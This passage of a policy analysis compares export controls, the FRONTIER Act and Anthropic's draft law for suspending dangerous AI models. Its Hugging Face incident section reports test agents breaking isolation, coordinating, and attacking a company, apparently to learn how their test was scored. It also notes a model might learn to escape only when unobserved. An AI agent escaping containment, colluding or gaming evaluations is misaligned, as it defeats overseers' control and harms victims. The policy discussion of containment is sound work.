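The U.S. House bill treats a model as deployed when its developer makes it available to others "in interstate or foreign commerce", which covers both American and foreign customers. An emergency order can apply to "particular persons or categories of persons", to certain uses, or to one channel, such as an API. The Secretary could therefore cut off only foreign users if the evidence suggested the danger came from them, but could also cut off Americans, which Lutnick's letter could not do.

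The two proposals cover different harms. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) notes that the draft leaves out AI-powered fraud. The FRONTIER Act covers some of this fraud, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes theft by false pretences when a model acts without meaningful human oversight. But the loss must exceed $1 billion in a single incident, so a model that cheated a million people in separate small scams might not be covered. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, while most accounts of Anthropic's draft mention only biological ones.

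The citizenship of an employee who works with model weights matters only under export-control law. Since BIS deleted ECCN 4E091 in November, the control list has had no entry specifically for model weights, so in most cases the employer would need a licence only if BIS sent another letter. The safety proposals instead address theft of the weights by anyone, regardless of nationality. Anthropic's framework recommends regular tests of a developer's defences against both intruders and its own staff.

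Licensing is a weak protection against theft because thieves ignore licence requirements. BIS can make good security a condition of sending weights abroad, but a developer that keeps its weights in California needs no licence, so it never has to meet the condition. The FRONTIER Act applies to that developer if it is large enough. But the bill has a small gap, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's "storage" while the emergency power covers only development, deployment and internal use. If a company stopped developing and using a dangerous model but kept it on a badly protected server, the Secretary might struggle to identify an activity that the power allows them to suspend.

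A foreign model sold to Americans is an import, so export controls do not restrict it, but they may restrict the data customers send to it. An American engineer who pastes controlled design data into a chatbot hosted in China has probably exported the data. BIS can also restrict foreign technology in American supply chains, as it did when it banned Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024, but that power does not come from export-control law.

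The FRONTIER Act covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" whose model passes the threshold. That would include a Chinese company selling API access to Americans, but collecting a fine from a company with no American assets would be difficult. The government would have a better chance against an American cloud provider that knowingly helped the developer offer a suspended model. It is much less clear that an order would bind a provider that had downloaded the weights independently, and according to National Law Review, anyone can download the leading Chinese models and host them anywhere.

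### Nationality, misuse and espionage

Misusing a model takes a harmful aim, some skill and access. A person's citizenship is poor evidence of their aims or skill. The FBI concluded, for example, that an American scientist at an Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

If would-be attackers are as common among Americans as among foreigners, banning foreign users stops no more of them than blocking the same number of users at random. Suppose a model has 100 million users, 70 million of them foreign, and ten users want to build a weapon. The ban would stop at most seven of the ten. The three Americans would keep their access, and so would any foreign attacker who can pass as an American or find one to forward the model's answers, a weakness the R Street Institute also pointed out. If attackers are more common in some countries, restricting those countries would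 work better, but the June order treated Canada and Russia alike.

Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch* argues that Anthropic could have limited the shutdown if it had collected its users' nationality, and calls this a drawback of designing for privacy. The data would have helped Anthropic obey the order but not find attackers, for which a user's requests and past conduct are more useful.

Nationality is much better evidence about espionage, where the danger is that a particular state obtains the model. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and a government can put pressure on an employee's relatives at home. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked for Google in California, with stealing confidential files on its AI data centres while secretly working with two Chinese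 companies. Employers also know who their staff are, because they must check that each person may legally work in the United States. R Street says the rule on foreign staff made compliance "completely impossible", but Anthropic could have restricted its own engineers individually, although it could not do the same with its customers.

Nationality is a crude test of loyalty, since most foreign engineers are not spies and some Americans are. The deemed-export rule also does not cover engineers with green cards. Security measures that apply to everyone are therefore needed as well. But export controls address a danger that both safety proposals leave out. If a rival's army used a model to plan its supply lines or design better radar, it might gain a large advantage without causing an incident with 50 casualties. Neither the Secretary under the FRONTIER Act nor a judge under Anthropic's draft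 could stop that use.

### Published software and open weights

The EAR do not apply to most published software and technology. Under section 734.7, a developer publishes software by making it available to the public without restricting further distribution, for example by posting it on a website that anyone can visit. The developer does not need BIS's permission first. A developer that makes people promise not to share the software before they can download it has probably not published it.

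If BIS required a licence for a developer's closed weights, the developer would need one to send them to a single laboratory in Shanghai. If the developer instead posted the same file online, the EAR would no longer apply, and that laboratory and every other could download it.

The exclusion avoids the serious free-speech problems that come with requiring permission to publish, and controlling a file that is already on thousands of computers would achieve little. BIS nonetheless keeps some published encryption software subject to the EAR, and in 2020 it added certain computer files for making guns on 3D printers. It could try to write a similar exception to the exclusion for dangerous weights. Its AI Diffusion Rule, which is now gone, instead exempted all published weights.

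Controls on closed American models also lose value as open models improve. In May 2026, National Law Review reports, CAISI judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI found GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. On those figures, keeping a closed model from foreign users may delay their access to similar abilities by less than a year. That delay could still be valuable if defenders use it to repair their software.

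The FRONTIER Act would apply before and during an open release. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification, so a developer that had sold a model through an API would have to report on it again if it then decided to publish the weights. If the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, an order could stop the publication.

The FRONTIER Act also treats existing open models differently than the AI Diffusion Rule did. The rule exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one. The bill excludes dangerous information that is already public only if people can get it from a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a broadly trained general-purpose model, so a developer could not use the exclusion by showing that a free Chinese model gives the same instructions. But the bill's definition of weapons risk also requires help "that is not publicly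 available", and the developer would argue that a free model's help is available to everyone. A court would have to reconcile the two phrases.

The bill can do little once a model's weights are published. An emergency order would not bind someone who has downloaded and modified the weights if that person has no connection to the developer and is not acting with it.

### The Hugging Face incident

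OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to July 11–13, 2026, and says the company found on July 20 that agents it was testing had probably carried it out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

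The attack came from agents that OpenAI was testing internally for hacking ability, and it did not depend on an export, a foreign customer or a stolen file. If Lutnick had sent OpenAI the same letter he sent Anthropic, some of its foreign engineers would have lost access to the model, but its American engineers could still have run the same test.

Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident as a loss of control. The post *Congress moves at tech pace* reads that term as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment, even if nobody is hurt, though it wants Congress to add a definition. A developer must report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident has occurred. Counting from July 20, the report would have been due on July 23, ten days after the attack ended. OpenAI voluntarily went public within that deadline, on July 21,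 which the post notes was five days after Hugging Face published its own account. The duty would matter more if the company preferred to keep quiet or the victim never noticed the intrusion.

The October draft includes a duty to report containment breaks, according to a statement by Cimino that thezvi reproduced. That duty would cover the July attack. Anthropic's June framework would have required less, because it lists a loss of control as reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury.

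Stopping the agents would have been harder, because both proposals require an imminent catastrophic risk. Baker Botts observed in November that none of the incidents the leading laboratories had recently disclosed had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Commerce could argue that agents able to break into one company might break into a hospital network next. That argument would be plausible but far from certain to succeed, because the agents seemed to be studying a scoring system.

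The FRONTIER Act does even less to prevent such an incident. It requires a large developer's framework to cover the security of model weights, but not how the developer keeps an agent from escaping a test. The Under Secretary could add this requirement by regulation, and an outside assessor might insist on it, but the bill doesn't require either of them to do so.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, called in August for new containment language because of the incident, as Kelley reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). He also wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. A useful containment duty would cover the testing environment. It could require developers to cut risky tests off from the internet, monitor the agents, and be able to stop them all at once.

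Requiring developers to isolate their tests would work better than relying on incident reports alone. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that a developer that has to report every escape might train its models to stop trying to escape, or might accidentally train them to try only when nobody is watching. Either way, the government would receive fewer reports. Isolation gives some protection in both cases because it does not depend on the model's good behaviour.

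### Encryption controls in the 1990s

The US government has tried to license exports of widely used software before. At the start of the 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition because foreign governments and criminals could use it to hide messages from American intelligence. Companies needed a licence from the State Department to export it, and the National Security Agency advised on the applications.

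The main limit was on the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. From 1992, companies could get quick approval for some mass-market programs with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. Netscape therefore offered its web browser in a strong version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else.

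The limit soon proved too low to keep encrypted data secure. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 machines to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. By then the government had moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and begun to let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to build in a way for officials to recover the keys. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

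Strong encryption was spreading abroad despite American export controls. Printed books were exempt, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the published source code of PGP, an American email encryption program, and rebuilt it. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. American companies were losing sales, and foreign buyers could still get the encryption that the controls were meant to deny them.

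The government was also losing in court. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked whether he could publish it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel agreed by two votes to one. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal promptly in court.

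That ruling did not become a lasting precedent because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, Commerce relaxed the rules. Companies could export encryption with keys of any length to most private customers after a technical review, and people could post source code publicly if they notified the government. Bernstein's case went back to the lower court, which dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against him.

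The old limits were still causing trouble in 2015, when researchers found that many web servers accepted the weak "export" keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them. Those exposed included Americans, whom the controls had never targeted.

The comparison with 1990s encryption controls is strongest for open-weight models. Once people have a copy, licensing cannot recover it, and foreign developers already publish capable alternatives. Access to a hosted model can be cut off. Anthropic ended all use of Fable 5 in one evening, whereas a company that sold encryption software in 1998 could not switch it off on a customer's computer in Berlin. A competent programmer could also rebuild an encryption program from a textbook, but could not reproduce a frontier model's weights that way. A government that controls access to a hosted model can therefore enforce its decision as officials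 in the 1990s could not, at least until someone steals the weights or trains an equivalent.

Bernstein's argument is also harder to make for weights. He wrote his source code partly for other mathematicians to read, while weights are billions of numbers that no person wrote and hardly anyone can interpret. A judge might find little speech in the weights and more in the model's replies. The panel objected to discretion, missing deadlines and slow review. Those objections, all of which could be made against Lutnick's letter, would still be relevant if a court decided that either the weights or the replies were protected speech.

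## Speed, evidence and review: the June facts under each law

Applying each proposed law to the facts Commerce faced on June 12 shows how far that law would meet the judges' objections in Bernstein's case. Officials had Amazon's finding that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and had consulted the NSA about it. Anthropic called the flaw minor and had not agreed to withdraw the model.

### The same afternoon under four procedures

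The last column assumes a law modelled on drug approval, with a power to suspend a product already on sale.

| | Export-control letter | FRONTIER Act order | Anthropic's draft | Approval before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding required | Risk of foreign military-intelligence use | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough at first | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | Safe enough to release; later, an imminent hazard |
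| Who bears the burden | Anthropic, when it applies for a licence | Commerce, with "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Commerce, before a judge who does not defer | The developer before release; the agency if it suspends |
| What officials must write down | The licence requirement | The basis for the order, the criteria for lifting it and any available fix | A case for the court | A decision on the application |
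| When Fable 5 stops | June 12 | June 12, if the danger leaves no time for notice | When a judge agrees | Before launch, or on the day of suspension |
| How long the stop can last | No limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | As the judge orders | Until the agency approves the model or lifts the suspension |
| Who can reverse it | Commerce, or a court on narrow grounds | The Secretary, or a court after a final order | The courts | The agency, or a court |

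The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would have let Lutnick act as fast as he did, because it allows a provisional order without a technical assessment. The NSA's informal view of Amazon's finding could therefore have been enough to support an order for the first 45 days. Lutnick would normally have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the flaw. He might have argued that the phone calls that day met this requirement, but the calls were poor notice if Anthropic's source is right that officials never explained the threat.

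Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have needed a judge's order, and it might not have been ready to ask for one. In the statement that thezvi reproduced, Cimino describes a request "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment". Amazon, as an investor and supplier, would be an odd choice for that role, so Commerce would probably have needed another evaluator to repeat the test first.

Requiring approval before release might not have changed what happened on June 12. Anthropic says the government tested Fable 5 and explicitly approved its launch. If the same officials had run a licensing office, they would presumably have licensed the model, because they did not receive Amazon's finding until two days after the launch. A licensing law therefore also needs a power to suspend.

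A stricter review might have found the flaw earlier, but it would also have delayed the release. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) describes the Secure AI Development Act, a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties. If such a review had taken 30 days from June 9, the public would have got Fable 5 on July 9, eight days after its actual return from suspension. Every other model reviewed, including harmless ones, would face a similar wait.

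### Eighteen days and forty-five

Lutnick withdrew his letter after 18 days. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could have lasted two and a half times as long. If he had served such an order on June 12 and used all the time the bill allows, the dates would have depended on how quickly Anthropic asked for a hearing.

| | Anthropic asks on June 13 | Anthropic asks on June 22, the last day |
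| --- | --- | --- |
| Congress receives the order by | June 15 | June 15 |
| Secretary must decide by | July 13 | July 22 |
| Provisional order lapses without a final order | July 20 | July 27 |
| A final order issued on that last day lapses unless renewed | October 18 | October 25 |
| Longest stop before a renewal | 128 days | 135 days |

Under this timetable, no judge would have considered the facts by June 30. If Anthropic had asked the Secretary on June 13 to rescind the order, it would have had an answer by June 27, three days before the actual withdrawal. That answer would have come from the official who had imposed the restriction.

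The bill would still have given Anthropic a written account of the danger and of what would end the restriction, which it lacked in June. If officials wanted Anthropic to block the technique in Amazon's report, they would have had to say so in writing on the first day. Anthropic's engineers could then have worked to meet that requirement while its negotiators argued about whether it was reasonable.

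The letter, by contrast, had no end date. If Anthropic had applied for a licence on June 13, the 90-day limit for a decision would have run to September 11, not counting any pauses while BIS waited for more information. A refusal would have left the restriction in place indefinitely. The bill therefore allows a longer stop than Anthropic experienced, but a much shorter one than export-control law allowed.

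### Whether the flaw threatened a catastrophe

By Anthropic's account, the flaw fell far below the threshold of $1 billion or 50 people that both safety proposals use. The FRONTIER Act counts a model's help with a cyber weapon only if that help is not publicly available, and Anthropic said other public models could find the same vulnerabilities.

If Sacks was right that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, the threshold could have been met, because a single cyberattack can cause more than $1 billion in damage. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malware that Russia's military released in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage. If Amazon's technique had given any Fable 5 customer all of Mythos 5's abilities, an attack on that scale would have been foreseeable.

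But Commerce would have had to show that the technique worked on much more dangerous requests than those Amazon is known to have tried. Moussouris describes researchers asking the model to fix flawed code, which does not show that. A Secretary might have considered Amazon's finding enough for a provisional order, especially if "impending" covers a danger some way off. A judge who owed Commerce no deference would probably have asked to see the technique work on a more dangerous request, and on the public evidence would have refused to suspend the model.

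Neither proposal would have covered Lutnick's stated reason, the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. Commerce could therefore have sent the same letter even if the FRONTIER Act had been law, and argued that the exclusivity clause did not apply. Sacks's post about a cyber weapon would have been Anthropic's best evidence that officials were really acting on fear of a catastrophe.

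### What a court can review today

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which covers most federal agencies, lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's powers or skips a required step. ECRA removes most of this protection by exempting export-control functions from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821).

The exceptions concern civil penalties, which BIS can impose only after offering a formal hearing. Anthropic could in theory have kept serving foreign customers and defended itself at that hearing. But a wilful violation of ECRA is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison, so no sensible executive would take that risk.

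Donohue (2026), in the Stanford Law Review, finds that the APA applies to a growing number of national-security instruments and that courts have narrowed its foreign-affairs exception. That trend is of little help in challenging an is-informed letter, because Congress wrote a separate exemption from the APA into ECRA.

A company can still argue that officials plainly exceeded the powers ECRA gives them. The leading case is *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo*, decided in 2022 by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Commerce had restricted exports to a Chinese yarn maker over alleged forced labour. The court refused to suspend the restriction because a company making this argument must show that the department violated a clear and specific command in the statute.

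Under this standard, arguing that access to a model is not an export would be a poor way to challenge the June letter, because the statute does not clearly settle the question. A better argument is that officials did not complete the identification process under section 4817, which a judge can check without deciding how dangerous Fable 5 was. Winning on that point would still leave Lutnick's other legal basis, section 744.22(b), in place.

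Courts can also hear constitutional claims when a law limits judicial review. In 2014, the D.C. Circuit ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The law barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the judges held that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. A developer with a valuable product on the market could make a similar claim.

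### The Pentagon case as a guide

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best recent evidence of how judges treat such claims. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She also found that the government owed Anthropic a fair procedure before acting, and that officials had shown no urgency that justified skipping it.

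Lin accepted that the government is owed deference on national security, but she compared officials' stated fear that Anthropic might sabotage its own models with their conduct. A few days before the ban, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. Immediately after the ban, his department was still pursuing a contract and told Anthropic "we are very close here".

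Anthropic also won most of its APA claims. Lin held that the designation was arbitrary and violated the statute it was issued under, and the government conceded procedural errors. ECRA would have barred those claims in a case about the June letter. Anthropic would have had to rely on the Constitution and on an argument that Commerce had exceeded its powers. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic's only claim that the government had exceeded its powers, based on the separation of powers, failed.

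The constitutional claims would have been harder to win as well. By August, the Pentagon was relying mainly on a lack of "trust", having conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Commerce had a stronger case in June because an outside company had found a specific flaw in a model already on sale. Officials also said they wanted to lift the restriction once the flaw was fixed, and they did.

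Even a court victory might have come too late. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the President and Hegseth announced the Pentagon ban on February 27 and a judge temporarily blocked it on March 27. That block came after 28 days, ten more than the June suspension lasted. The final ruling took 181 days, and Faegre Drinker reports that Judge Lin then stayed it for a week so the government could appeal. In a parallel case, Metz reports, the D.C. Circuit declined for now to halt the supply-chain risk designation.

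### Secret evidence and lost hours

Security officials object that hearings can expose classified evidence, and the FRONTIER Act gives them some reason to worry. At a hearing, the Secretary must give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied", with no exception for classified material. Elsewhere, the bill allows a classified annex for Congress and security redactions in published orders. Read literally, the hearing provision would require the Secretary to either disclose a secret source to the developer or leave that source out of the case.

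If officials had learned from an intercepted message that a China-linked group was using Mythos 5, showing the message to Anthropic might have revealed how they got it. Congress could solve much of this problem by letting a judge read the original in private while the developer received a summary detailed enough to respond to. Courts already examine classified evidence this way, and the Ralls ruling required the government to disclose only unclassified evidence.

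Some developers could also see more than a summary. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its cleared staff could have read an NSA assessment if the agency had agreed that they needed to know its contents. A newcomer without a clearance could not get one during a 45-day order, so a law that relied on cleared staff would favour established companies.

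The other objection is that a hearing takes hours, during which an attacker can use the model. In June, about nine hours passed between the 1 p.m. call that Anthropic's source describes and the shutdown that evening. A judge on call could have ruled on a short emergency request in that time if the law allowed a temporary order on preliminary evidence. There would not have been time for a full trial of the technical dispute.

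### Laws that stop first and hear later

The workplace-safety orders that thezvi cited in his reply to Cimino already work roughly this way. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, an order a court issues without notice to the employer can last no more than five days. If Commerce had obtained such an order against Fable 5 on June 12, it would have expired on June 17 unless the department had faced Anthropic in court.

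Drug law lets the executive act without a judge. Under 21 U.S.C. § 355(e), the Secretary of Health and Human Services can immediately suspend a drug's approval on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health". The Secretary must then promptly notify the manufacturer and offer an expedited hearing. The statute forbids the Secretary to delegate this power, so a politically accountable official must take responsibility for using it.

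The best-known use came in 1977, when Secretary Joseph Califano suspended phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. He considered how likely and severe the harm would be while the ordinary withdrawal process continued. He also considered the danger of taking patients off the drug abruptly, and gave them about 90 days to change treatment. A federal judge declined to block the suspension.

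This precedent shows that a fair procedure need not always come before a stop. It also supports a broad reading of "imminent", because the Food and Drug Administration's regulations allow officials to find a hazard before the final injury occurs. But Califano had years of medical reports about one drug, whereas Commerce had a new finding about a model that had been on sale for three days. The government has also used the drug power so rarely that its record offers little evidence of how well officials would handle a power they might want to use several times a year.

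### How likely the harm has to be

A stop is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this and do not estimate the dangers of any real model.

Suppose switching off a model costs its users and developer $20 million a day. Suppose also that, if the alarm is real, each day the model stays on carries a 0.5 percent chance of an attack that causes $10 billion in damage. Switching it off removes only 90 percent of that risk, because some attackers would succeed with other tools. If the alarm is real, switching the model off therefore saves an expected 0.005 × 0.9 × $10 billion, or $45 million a day. Officials should switch it off if they think the probability that the alarm is real is above 20/45, or about 44 percent.

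The result depends heavily on how much of the danger the stop prevents. If attackers can get nearly the same help elsewhere, so that switching off the model prevents only 10 percent of the danger, the saving falls to $5 million a day and the stop is a mistake even if the alarm is certainly real. This was the core of Anthropic's argument in June. If the attack would instead cause $100 billion in damage and the stop prevents 90 percent of the danger, the saving rises to $450 million a day, and a 4.4 percent chance that the alarm is real is enough to justify the stop.

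Suppose, in the same example, that a judge needs three days and then always decides correctly. If the alarm is real, waiting for the judge loses three days of protection, worth $25 million a day net of the cost of the stop, or $75 million in total. If the alarm is false, waiting avoids an unnecessary shutdown, and the saving depends on how long officials would have taken to correct their mistake. The table gives the probability that the alarm is real above which stopping the model immediately is better than waiting for the judge.

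| Time officials take to correct a false alarm | Attack would cause $10 billion | Attack would cause $100 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 days | 44% | 4% |
| 18 days, as in June | 83% | 22% |
| 45 days, the longest provisional order | 92% | 41% |

For the middle row and the smaller attack, a mistaken 18-day stop costs $360 million, so stopping first is better only if *p* × $75 million exceeds (1 − *p*) × $360 million.

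A fast hearing after the stop thus makes it reasonable to act on much weaker evidence. Supporters of emergency powers have as much reason as developers to want a fast hearing, because a Secretary who can correct a mistake in three days can respond to alarms too doubtful to justify a 45-day shutdown. On these numbers, the FRONTIER Act would work better if a judge could review the preliminary evidence within the first week. If even a few hours of access could let someone start a pandemic, the loss from waiting would be far larger than in either column, and officials should act first on quite weak evidence.

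### How favouritism would come to light

Officials can have a good reason to restrict one company first, so outsiders who suspect favouritism need to compare its treatment with that of its rivals. An is-informed letter gives them almost no basis for that comparison, because Commerce does not have to say whether it has tested rival models. Just Security suggested that the department could end speculation about its motives by explaining the threat and saying whether other models might have similar vulnerabilities.

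The Pentagon case shows how much a court can learn from a written record. Lin called the government's record "slim". Its whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government produced that record because the APA lets a judge review an agency's reasons. Under ECRA's exemption, Anthropic would probably have had to seek the documents behind the June letter through ordinary requests for evidence, which officials could have resisted by claiming secrecy.

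The FRONTIER Act makes it harder to invent reasons for an order later, because even a provisional order must state its preliminary basis. The Secretary must also report to Congress at least twice a year on every order, every hearing outcome and any changes to the published methods for judging risk. If the Secretary changed a test just before using it against an unpopular company, the report would have to include the change. At the hearing, the developer could present its own tests of competing models, like those of GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 that Anthropic made public in June.

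But the Secretary would not have to explain why those competitors stayed on the market. Congress could require the Secretary to list in every order the comparable models that officials had tested by the same method, with the results, and to disclose if they had tested only one model. An emergency may leave no time for other tests, so their absence would not prove bad faith, but the Secretary could reasonably be expected to run them before making the order final.

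Anthropic's draft better protects a company against unfair punishment, because a judge who does not defer to Commerce can ask about the other models before any restriction begins. Neither proposal does as much about unfair leniency. If evaluators reported an imminent risk at two companies and Commerce acted against only one, the restricted company might never learn about the other report. The FRONTIER Act's reports to Congress must cover the orders the Secretary issued, but the bill does not expressly require them to include warnings the Secretary ignored. Congress could add those warnings to the reports, in a classified annex if necessary.

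Under a law requiring approval before release, the most useful evidence would be the dates on which each developer applied, completed its application and received an answer. If the agency published them, an unusually long wait would be easy to see but harder to interpret, because few companies build frontier models and a slow decision might reflect a difficult test. A developer that suspected the agency of holding a grudge would still need its written questions and test results to find out what caused the delay.

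## What the government keeps and loses in dealing with foreign states

The exclusivity clause in the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would stop the Commerce Department from using export controls to impose restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk, but would let it keep using them for other reasons. Whether a particular export control survives would therefore depend mostly on the reason officials give for it.

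### Three cases under the clause

Suppose BIS requires a licence to send a closed model's weights to China because Chinese weapons designers could use the model. Helping a rival's army is not in itself a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it, so the requirement stands. But if BIS also cited the risk that a Chinese laboratory might strip out the safeguards and let terrorists design a pathogen, the developer could argue that BIS was acting because of a catastrophic risk and had used the wrong procedure.

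Because the bill defines "imminent" loosely, a Secretary might persuade a court that the word covers distant dangers. That would let the Secretary issue more emergency orders, but it would also add to the reasons that BIS may not use.

Some transfers of weights fall outside the clause, whatever BIS's reason for restricting them. The clause covers selling a copy to a customer in Shanghai, because that is deployment. It does not list storage, so BIS could arguably restrict keeping a backup in a data centre there, even on grounds of catastrophic risk.

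A dispute over a repeat of the June letter would be harder to decide. Lutnick's stated reason, foreign military intelligence, falls outside the clause, so Anthropic would have to use other evidence, such as Sacks's post about a cyber weapon, to show that officials acted because they believed Fable 5 was dangerous. Commerce's lawyers would then have to play down the officials' alarm. Anthropic would not have to concede that the officials were right.

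The way the order ended would help Anthropic. Commerce lifted it after the company trained a new classifier and promised to report malicious activity, and those measures do little to stop a Russian officer from opening an account under a false name. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Mythos 5 was also to stay confined to approved American organisations, a condition that fits Lutnick's stated reason better.

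Commerce could also answer that it had feared a cyberattack causing far less than $1 billion in damage, which can still be serious. The clause would then not apply, and BIS could cut off foreign users by letter over a danger too small to justify an emergency order. This would be perverse, because the government would face fewer limits when the danger was smaller.

If the clause did apply, only the developer could ask a court to enforce it, not a foreign customer or an American company with foreign staff, such as Legion LegalTech.

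If Commerce justified the same letter on military-intelligence grounds alone, and its internal records supported that reason, the clause would not help Anthropic. The company would have to rely on the limits already in export-control law, such as the reference to "specific exports" in section 744.22(b). Congress could close this gap by forbidding any licence requirement that covers all foreign users of a hosted model, whatever the justification. BIS would still be free to restrict users linked to named countries or companies, so the government would keep the power to act against foreign spies.

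The Remote Access Security Act would widen the gap, because it would give BIS express power over foreign access. The version the House passed in January does not mention the FRONTIER Act's emergency section. If both became law, BIS could use the new power for military intelligence reasons, but the exclusivity clause would still bar it from acting on fear of an imminent catastrophe.

Anthropic's October draft is harder to assess because the company has not published it. CNA and Business Today report that it would bar other agencies from suspending a model, and the ban they describe is not limited to particular grounds, so it might stop the Pentagon from halting a model even over espionage. But a licence requirement is not literally a suspension, and Anthropic itself switched off Fable 5 in June, so one could argue that the ban does not cover licensing. The FRONTIER Act avoids that argument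 by also covering actions that restrict or condition a model's use.

As reported, Anthropic's draft would still allow Commerce to require a licence for sending model weights to China. It is less certain that Commerce could still send a letter requiring licences worldwide. Business Today reports that Commerce could not shut down a model on its own, even after finding an imminent risk, so a judge would have to decide whether a licence requirement that nobody can meet amounts to a shutdown. Commerce would have the better argument if the letter cited only military intelligence, especially since Anthropic's Cimino has said the draft does not change export controls.

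### Four uses of export controls

An emergency order can single out foreign users, but only while there is a danger of catastrophe. Export controls are a routine tool of foreign policy, and they have uses that neither safety proposal replaces. Most of these uses depend on an object crossing a border.

| Use | Chips | Closed weights | Hosted models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat countries differently | Yes, by destination | Yes, by destination | Partly; users can hide where they are |
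| Follow the item when someone resells it | Yes, despite smuggling | In law, though copies are hard to trace | No item to follow; the provider can close an account |
| Name foreign companies | Yes | Yes | Only if access is an export |
| Offer concessions in a negotiation | Yes | Possibly | Little to offer China; more leverage over allies |

Under re-export rules, a distributor in Dubai that buys restricted Nvidia chips needs an American licence to resell them to a company in Shanghai, although neither party is American. BIS can also attach conditions to what a buyer makes with the chips. When it reopened some sales of H200-class chips to China in January 2026, it required nine certifications, according to National Law Review. One commits cloud companies that receive the chips not to transfer model weights trained on them.

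The provider of a hosted model already has more control than a re-export rule could give. If a customer in London resells its access to someone in Moscow, the provider can cut off both by closing the customer's account. The provider has to be able to detect the resale, but it needs no legal power to close the account.

BIS puts foreign companies on its Entity List, and anyone sending a listed company items covered by the control then needs a licence. In June, Commerce held off adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the list, according to *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre (深圳市商务发展促进中心). The same issue reported the order against Anthropic's models. Whatever the reason for the delay, officials can offer to drop a listing they have prepared but not yet made.

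Washington also threatened Chinese AI companies with investigations and sanctions in July, after accusing Moonshot AI of distilling American models to build its Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on July 27 that distillation was widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). Listing Moonshot under export controls would make it harder for the company to buy chips. It would restrict Moonshot's accounts on American models only if access counts as an export, and even then the company could try to open new ones through intermediaries.

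The FRONTIER Act offers nothing comparable. An emergency order would in theory cover a distilled copy of a suspended model, but it would not bind a laboratory in Beijing that made the copy independently.

Chips also give Washington something to bargain with. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge after the H20 letter of April 2025, and the administration could allow those sales again in July because Chinese buyers still wanted the chips. Hosted models give Washington much less to offer Beijing. Anthropic already blocks use of its products from inside China, so withdrawing a licence requirement would restore few lawful sales there. The customers who would lose most from a letter like Lutnick's are in countries such as Britain, Japan and France, which Washington has less reason to coerce.

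### The switch and the allies

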